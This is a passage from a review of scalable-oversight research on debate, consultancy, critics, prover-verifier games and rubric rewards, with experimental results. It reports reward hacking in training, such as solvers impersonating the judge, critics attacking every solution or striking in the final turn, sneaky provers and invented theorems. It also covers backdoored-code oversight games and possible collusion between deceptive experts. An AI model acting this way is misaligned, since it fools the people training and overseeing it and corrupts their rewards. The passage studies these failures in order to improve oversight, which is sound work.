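Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether these results carry over to other kinds of advantage. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three, the experts could see a source text that the judge could not. The other six covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and questions about images, and the judge saw everything the experts saw. The experts were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and four language models of different strengths acted as judges.

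Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but its results were much weaker when compared with the judge working alone. Where the text was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, but all the judges did better still when they could read the text themselves. On text-only tasks where nothing was hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself.

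This suggests that much of debate's success with the stories came from giving judges quotations they could not otherwise get. Judges who can already see the problem need help with the reasoning, and debate gave them little or no benefit. Reducing the exchange from three rounds to one made no significant difference, although in theory debate relies mostly on the later rounds.

Kenton and colleagues remain fairly optimistic. Their judges had been trained extensively to answer questions directly but probably very little to judge debates, so some practice might improve them. The experts had also been trained to be honest, which may have made them bad at lying. Both explanations are reasonable, but the study provides no evidence for either.

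### What should debate have to beat?

In these experiments, the experimenters tell the consultant to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Debate's advantage over consultancy may therefore show little more than that judges do better when they always hear both sides than when they hear only the wrong side in half the cases.

In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed a stronger baseline, in which the expert chooses which answer to defend. Developers would reward the expert for convincing the judge and use the answer it chose. This could work even with an expert that wants to deceive, provided that true answers are easier to argue for. The expert would then get more reward for defending the truth, so training would push it to do so.

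Trained open consultancy could beat debate in some circumstances. If a judge's reactions are so erratic that the true side wins only 52% of debates, deciding each question with a single debate will give the right answer only 52% of the time. A trained expert that knows the true side is slightly more likely to win, but can't predict how the judge will react to a particular argument, will choose the true side every time. Roger gave a 70% chance that trained open consultancy would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on questions about hidden stories.

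One of the researchers behind the earlier experiments defended the 50/50 design in the comments. If a model is right 90% of the time when it chooses freely, a judge can score 90% by always agreeing, which makes it hard to tell how much information the method itself provides. Starting from 50% makes that easier to see. The researcher also said that open consultancy should be compared with a debate in which the model chooses its answer first. Roger agreed that a random consultant is useful for finding out how to improve debate, but he thought debate should have to beat the strongest alternative if the goal is to learn how best to use an untrusted expert.

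Another commenter questioned the assumption that true answers are easier to argue for. A model could write a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one of them might accept either. In a debate, the judge can compare the two. If a false argument is more convincing than a true one, open consultancy gives the wrong answer whenever a deceptive expert wants it to, while a consultant assigned a side at random argues for the truth half the time.

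Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy and open debate without training, by selecting the sessions in which Gemini, the expert, had been assigned the answer it would have chosen. Gemini's choice was right on 88% of questions with hidden text, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images. In open consultancy, judges found Gemini about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they noticed its wrong answers much more often, but they also rejected more of its correct ones.

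Overall accuracy can hide this difference. Suppose Gemini is right on 84% of questions. A judge who always agrees with it scores 84%. A judge who accepts 90% of its right answers and rejects half of its wrong ones scores

0.84 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.50 = 83.6%

The totals are almost the same, but only the second judge would give the model a reason to correct its mistakes. In the actual results, open consultancy was more accurate overall than open debate on tasks where text was hidden. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, while weaker judges did worse with open debate.

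Recchia and colleagues ran experiments in which people knew that the model was usually right. They conclude that an oversight method should have to do better than simply accepting the model's answers. Few of the comparisons with consultancy apply that test. The test is hard to pass when the model is very accurate, and passing it matters most on questions the model gets wrong.

### Scoring honesty directly

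Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried their own measure on 100 school mathematics problems. GPT-4o mini was the judge, and the experts were stronger models, some with a calculator that the judge did not have. The researchers compared debate and consultancy with a method they call propaganda, which stands in for ordinary RLHF. In propaganda, the judge reads a single argument and cannot ask questions.

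These results use a version of the score based on squared errors, 2 × (p_T − p_F), which has a maximum of 2. A judge working alone also has a score, because a model could earn a reward for agreeing with what the judge already believes.

| Method | Score difference | Extra belief in the true answer, p_T − p_F |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.283 to 0.367 | 14 to 18 points |
| Propaganda | 1.229 | 61 points |
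| Judge alone | 1.235 | 62 points |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.366 to 1.423 | 68 to 71 points |

Debate performed best, but its lead over the judge alone was only 7 to 9 points, on easy problems with a single judge. Consultancy did far worse than having no expert. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think the judge's questions gave the consultant more chances to persuade the judge. That may be part of the reason, but the consultant, unlike the other experts, was also told that it did not matter whether its arguments were correct.

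The measure compares a model told to be honest with one told to lie, which is a limitation of every experiment of this kind. A model that had learned to deceive through training might lie in other ways, and much better.

### Success at a fixed skill gap

The four games of Engels and colleagues allow a different comparison because the skill gap between the two sides can vary. The researchers used 14 models, not all of which played every game. In Debate, the judge saw no source text. In Backdoor Code, the altered program had to pass its usual tests but fail on one secret input. The overseer checked the program five times and went with the majority result. In Wargames, a narrator model decided the outcome after five simulated months.

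Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that Debate had the highest success rate at a fixed gap, although the rates generally fell as the gap grew. But guessing wins half of all debates and almost none of the other games. Debate's 51.7% success rate at a gap of 400 points is about 3% of the way from guessing to perfect success ((51.7 − 50)/50), the lowest share of the four games.

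The games also differ in what the overseer has to do, so we can't use their success rates to tell which method would work best on the same task. The 400-point figures are extrapolations, since the strongest and weakest models in the experiment were only 274 points apart. In the Backdoor Code games the models actually played, even the strongest attackers did not win significantly more than half the time against the weakest overseers.

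The trends within each game are more useful. In Debate, judges improved as their general ability increased. More capable debaters were no better at getting the judge to pick their side, as one would expect when debaters compete with each other. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from general ability than overseers did. Stronger attackers' backdoors were no harder to spot but more likely to work.

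### Letting the experts change their minds

Debaters have to defend their side even after they realise it is wrong. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let two experts work together instead. Each expert reads the other's argument, looks for the crux (the premise or step that causes the disagreement), and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then reads the whole exchange.

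The researchers collected 620 very difficult multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and exactly one was right. On their own, the judges, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B, answered only about a fifth of them correctly. "Separate arguments" in the table means the judge read arguments from both experts, who had no contact with each other.

| Experts | Judge alone | Debate | Separate arguments | Disagreement resolution | Better expert alone |
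|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 52.2% | 59.3% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 46.3% | 54.6% | 67.6% | 64.9% |
| Average | 19.6% | 49.2% | 57.0% | 62.1% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of questions, experts and judge. But debate was a weak baseline, scoring slightly below 50%. A judge picking at random between the two experts' answers would have scored 50%, because exactly one expert was right on each question. Always following the better expert would have beaten both methods on average, but developers would first have to find out which expert was better.

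The judge had little effect on the result. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and when GPT-4o mini was the judge, it accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. The method's accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on whether the experts' discussion reaches the right answer. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic problems, judges scored only about 38% with GPT-4o and Claude as the experts. On every question, one of the two had started with the right answer, but they usually settled on the wrong one. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap.

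They also assume that the experts are trying to find the truth, and acknowledge that a dishonest expert would be a problem for both their method and debate. The experiment is good evidence that honest models can resolve some of their disagreements. But oversight also has to work when a model is dishonest, and two copies of a deceptive model could agree very quickly. The advantage disappeared with stronger judges, and debate did slightly better.

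### One critique may be enough

The experiment by Elasky and colleagues comes closest to testing self-critique alongside debate. A stronger model answered a programming or logic problem and argued for its answer. The same model, acting as critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker judge saw the problem and the whole exchange, then decided whether the answer was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, which used the same answer and defence but no critic. The model never had to defend an answer it had not chosen.

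The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising incorrect ones, so a judge can't get a high score by approving everything.

| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Gain from adding the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |
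| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |

The second and third rows show no significant effect. With simpler instructions, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points but was still significant. Where the critic helped, judges approved fewer wrong answers and rejected correct ones at nearly the same rate. A critic might, for example, point out an input that makes a program fail, which the judge can then try.

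In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge mostly summarised the criticism without checking it. Elasky and colleagues suggest that these differences explain the results, but call this a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs. It would also explain why debate helped some of Kenton and colleagues' judges so little, although the two experiments used different formats.

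Removing the later rounds of the debate made no measurable difference. One independent critique provided most of the benefit of the full debate with less compute, which is encouraging for self-critique. But this critic wasn't trained to find flaws, unlike OpenAI's critics, and the judges were all language models. The later rounds might also matter more on problems where the judge can't check the critique and needs the other side to expose a false one.

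### The comparisons that are missing

Gho and colleagues made the only comparison of market making with debate, a brief one that involved neither training nor a human judge. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues say that a benchmark should be able to compare all four proposals, but they tested none of them. The 2026 study by Shi and colleagues comes closest to testing decomposition with people who judge with AI help, but it did not include debate.

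One reason for the gap is that researchers can easily imitate debate by prompting two existing models to argue and showing a judge the transcript. Amplification, recursive reward modelling and market making rely on help from models already trained to give it, so prompting alone leaves out more of each method.

The usual measures don't fit all of these methods either. Judge accuracy suits critique and debate, where a judge reads an exchange and decides. Amplification and market making are meant to produce a model that answers directly, so researchers would have to measure that model's accuracy after training. The agent score difference depends on a model that gains by persuading the judge, but in amplification by imitation, the model gains only by matching the assisted person's answer. To apply the measure there, researchers would first have to define dishonest play, perhaps as a helper giving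 false replies to subquestions.

A fair comparison would also have to control how much computation and how much of the judge's time each method uses. Khan and colleagues gave one consultant as many words as two debaters combined, so that neither method showed the judge more text. Amplification might use hundreds of calls to the model for one question, while self-critique uses two or three. Without limits, the method that uses more resources could win just by getting more attempts.

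## Training models on assisted judgements

Most comparisons so far test whether a judge reaches the right verdict on existing answers. Under the proposals, training a model on these verdicts should also make it better at its task and more honest. A judge with an excellent record on existing answers can still be a poor source of rewards, because training changes the answers that the judge sees.

### How training exploits a judge who is right 95% of the time

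Suppose a judge with an AI assistant accepts or rejects a model's answers to 100 questions. The judge accepts all 60 correct answers and rejects 35 of the 40 wrong ones. The judge accepts the other five because neither the judge nor the assistant notices that they cite a theorem that doesn't exist. The judge is right about 95 of the 100 answers.

Now suppose the model earns a reward for every accepted answer. On the questions it can't solve, one attempt in eight cites an invented theorem. If the model makes 20 attempts at such a question, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (7/8)²⁰, or about 93%. No other attempts at these questions earn a reward, so training makes invented theorems more common. The judge's standards stay the same, but the results change:

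| Stage | Correct answers | Wrong answers accepted | Approval | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 5 | 65% | 95% |
| The model invents theorems when it can't solve the problem | 60 | 40 | 100% | 60% |
| The model always invents theorems, because that is easier | 0 | 100 | 100% | 0% |

Without the right answers, developers can't distinguish the last two rows from each other, or from a model that has learned to solve everything. The judge's 95% was an average over the answers the model used to give, but the outcome of training depends on the score of the most successful kind of wrong answer. An assistant that exposes the invented theorem nine times out of ten cuts the average reward for using it to 0.1, but the model may then find another trick.

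### Which procedure gives the best reward labels?

In their May 2026 experiment, Elasky and colleagues treated each verdict as a label that could serve as a reward in training, and measured which procedure produced the most accurate labels. The critic assessed the stronger model's answer and did not write a rival one.

The gains in the previous section are relative to open consultancy. The researchers also tested a judge that saw only the problem and the answer, which is close to ordinary training with a model as judge. The table gives macro-F1 scores, as percentages, on 976 programming problems. Qwen3.5-122B wrote both the answers and the criticism.

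| What the judge saw | Smaller judge (Qwen3.5-35B) | Judge of the critic's size (Qwen3.5-122B) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 66.1 | 80.1 |
| Answer and its defence | 69.2 | 80.5 |
| Answer and the critic's opening | 84.6 | 84.7 |
| Full debate | 83.3 | 83.7 |

With a critic, the smaller judge did as well as the larger one. The larger judge gained only about 3 points over consultancy, because it could already spot most of the errors itself. Also simplifying its instructions reduced the gain to 1.9 points, which is small enough to be due to chance. Adding a second consultant to defend a separate answer, instead of a critic, made no significant difference to the smaller judge in the table and lowered an even weaker judge's score by 5.6 points.

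In the three pairs of models where the critic helped, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Elasky and colleagues consider approving a wrong answer a more important error for training than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model to repeat the wrong answer, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

The critic made another judge, gpt-oss-20B, less careful. In a sample of its correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking 67 to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16 to 31% with one. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a rewritten account that adds a mathematics task, concludes that the judge needs a minimum level of capability. A suitable judge is therefore weak enough to need the critic but strong enough to check its claims.

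Tests with known answers can also be wrong. In the team's earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges approved 90% of answers marked incorrect after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers traced this to the benchmark, where they found problems in 646 of 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series of dates that included both ends of a range, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, the judge approved, and the benchmark counted this as the judge's mistake.

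The study's main limitation is that it did not train a model on the labels. The answers came from models that had never been rewarded for exploiting this judge's weaknesses, so the scores correspond to the first row of the 95% example.

### What happens once training starts

Researchers can imitate training with less compute by having a model write many answers and keeping the one the judge likes best. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) reports such a test with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On ten programming questions, choosing from more answers raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, and also selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference. The main analysis covered only 28 questions, with a further check on 30 chosen at random. Choosing among finished answers also can't reveal tricks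 that a model would learn gradually and use on every question.

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained models with reinforcement learning on competition mathematics in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. With a weak judge, the solver became more accurate than one trained by consultancy, though less accurate than one trained on the known answers. The critic learned to condemn every solution in strong language. In a longer version of the debate, it first said that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. These results come from a single run of each method.

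The best evidence so far comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the reward.) A smaller, fixed Gemini model acted as judge and voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The researchers used the known answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison run.

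| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers. With the judge alone, the solver's reward kept rising after its accuracy peaked and began to fall. The solver learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did so almost every time. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters more than the narrower gap because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

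Exploitation came faster when the judge picked the better of two solutions, as in ordinary human feedback, than when it judged one at a time. When the researchers weakened the judge, a critic alone protected it less, but letting the solver reply to the critic restored much of the protection.

The critic also exploited the judge. Without a length limit, it wrote long critiques and won on almost every problem, so the researchers capped critiques at 50 to 150 words. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions, but they learned to attack these too, because only rejections earned them a reward. Training for reward also led solvers that were told to give wrong answers to soon ignore the instruction and solve the problems. An instruction is probably much easier to override than a dishonest habit learned in training.

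In a blog post about the study, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie, because developers keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues the client's case, guilty or not. But self-critique needs critiques that inform a person, and this training does not produce them. In a separate test, a critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth learned only slowly. The same model learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when it gave the verdict itself. This resembles the gap that Saunders and colleagues found between the flaws a model can detect and those it can explain.

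### Training the judge too

A trick that fools an unchanging judge once will keep working, so prover-verifier games train the judge as well. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this idea at OpenAI on primary-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A large model, the prover, earned rewards for correct, convincing solutions in a helpful role and for wrong, convincing solutions in a sneaky role. After each round, they trained a new small model as the judge, or verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, including those from earlier rounds.

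The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to check each solution. Solutions from a model trained only to get the right answer became harder to check as training went on, and eventually almost unreadable. The helpful prover's solutions stayed as easy to check as at the start, and its accuracy rose, but less than that of the model trained only on correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall in accuracy a legibility tax. They suggest avoiding it by training one model to find the answer and another to explain it.

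For comparison, they also rewarded the prover for the verifier's score alone. In each round, they trained the prover until its accuracy fell below 20%, then trained a new verifier on its solutions. Later verifiers generally took longer to exploit, but there was no significant sign that people found the solutions easier to check.

The game trains the judge against deliberate deception, which recursive reward modelling and self-critique don't require. But it needs an answer key to determine which solutions count as sneaky. The best verifiers were much smaller than the prover. A verifier of the same size did not become harder to fool, possibly because the prover could predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues suggest a future version in which the prover argues alternately for and against an answer, and note its similarity to market making.

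In 2022, Yuntao Bai and others at Anthropic replaced many human judgements with a model's in a method called Constitutional AI. The model criticised and revised its own answers according to a list of principles written by people. It then used the principles to compare pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a reward model for harmlessness on these comparisons. Constitutional AI includes the critique and revision steps of self-critique, but people did not check each critique and contributed their judgement mainly by writing the principles.

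Critiques can also train a model without serving as rewards. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model criticises a stronger model's answers, and a filter keeps the most useful critiques. The stronger model then learns to give, without seeing the critique, the answer it would have given after seeing it. This is much like distillation in iterated amplification, with a weak critic in place of the person. The method improved the stronger model's results on tests of instruction following and difficult science questions.

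### DeepSeekMath-V2: checking the checker

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek built the training system closest to recursive reward modelling, described in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They trained a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language. Rewarding correct final answers works poorly for this task, because many proofs have no final answer and a model can reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning.

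Three parts of the system learn:

1. A verifier reads a proof, lists its flaws and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. It earns a higher reward the closer its score is to a mathematician's.
2. A meta-verifier checks whether the flaws on the verifier's list are real and justify the score. It learns from mathematicians' ratings of such lists.
3. A proof writer trains on the verifier's scores. It also has to assess its own proof.

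The second step is necessary because a verifier could score a bad proof correctly while inventing the flaws it reports. Multiplying its reward by the meta-verifier's rating removes most of the benefit of doing so. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. However, the meta-verifier produced these ratings, so part of the increase could reflect analyses that it rates more highly but that are no better.

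For a response in the right format, the proof writer's reward is

0.76 × proof's score + 0.24 × accuracy of its own score × quality of its self-assessment

Accuracy here is 1 minus the difference between the writer's score for its proof and the verifier's. If the verifier gives a worthless proof 0, the writer can still earn 0.24 by also scoring it 0, but earns nothing by giving it a perfect 1. This rewards honesty as long as the verifier is right. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw and gives the proof 1, the writer can earn the full reward by scoring it 1 but only 0.76 by scoring it 0.

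As the proofs improved, their flaws became harder to find, so the mathematicians looked at several of the verifier's analyses before scoring a proof. Assisted judgements like these are the central step of recursive reward modelling. But in the last two rounds, the system replaced the mathematicians entirely. It ran the verifier many times on each proof, had the meta-verifier check the reported flaws, and used the lowest score with enough confirmed support. A proof counted as correct if no run found a genuine flaw. A proof whose flaws the verifier always misses would therefore enter the training data as an example of good work, although Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

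With a great deal of computation for each problem, the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, not the system itself. The results show that a model can learn a great deal from a trained verifier, but not how much the meta-verifier contributed. Experts who could recognise a valid proof supplied the first set of scores for this system, but nobody could score a thirty-year transport plan with the same confidence.

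### Kimi K2 and written criteria

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, uses its own judgements as rewards for tasks such as creative writing. According to the summary *Kimi K2*, the model writes several responses, then acts as critic and compares them in pairs against rubrics (lists of criteria), some of which come from people. The critic first learned from preference data. During reinforcement learning, it keeps training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) describes this as a way of grounding the critic's subjective judgements.

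Moonshot calls this a self-critique reward, but it leaves out the main step of the method Saunders and colleagues proposed, in which a critic points out flaws to a person, who decides whether they are real. Moonshot's critic instead ranks responses for a training program. The ground truth that keeps the critic accurate also comes from other tasks, and a critic that gets better at spotting a wrong proof may not get better at recognising a dull story. Kimi K2 did well on many benchmarks, but these scores reflect all of its training, so they don't show the effect of the self-critique reward alone. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3, and *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* lists the model's training methods among the details the company had not disclosed.

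Other developers use rubrics without training the grader. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model uses a reference answer to write criteria for each question, so the reward depends on that answer. The model sorts the criteria into essential, important and optional points and common pitfalls. Compared with training on a single overall rating, training on these rubrics produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, and 7% on a set of difficult science questions. Like the plan for judging a fantasy novel, this method splits the evaluation into parts, and both are weaker if the list of parts is incomplete.

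*Autorubric* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model using rubric scores as the reward. Experts wrote the rubrics, with about seven criteria for each of 402 prompts. On prompts held back from training, the average score rose from 75.6% to 79.5%, and the number of responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. This is weak evidence of better answers, because the researchers also used the held-back prompts to choose which version of the model to keep, and they measured success with the same kind of score that the model was trained to increase. Scores on the training prompts peaked in the third of five passes through the data and then declined.

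*Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) warns that a model that writes its own criteria might list a few trivial requirements and then meet them all, so it adds a reward for satisfying a separate reference rubric. Still, a model's own criteria can be informative. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), a model's reasoning improved when its only reward came from rubrics it had proposed for its reasoning steps. Random rewards brought no improvement, so the gain did not come from the extra training alone. Confirming the improvement required tasks with known answers.

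*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) takes some of the judging away from the grader model. For certain criteria, the grader only copies the relevant value from the response, and a separate program calculates the score. This leaves less room for persuasion, but it works only for criteria that a program can score.

Rubrics can also penalise honesty. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests model-written rubrics on questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. In one medical example, the evidence included no trials on preventing an infection and no figure for how likely prevention was. The rubric still scored an unsupported inference above an answer that kept to the evidence. A model trained on that rubric would learn to guess, and its higher scores would look like improvement.
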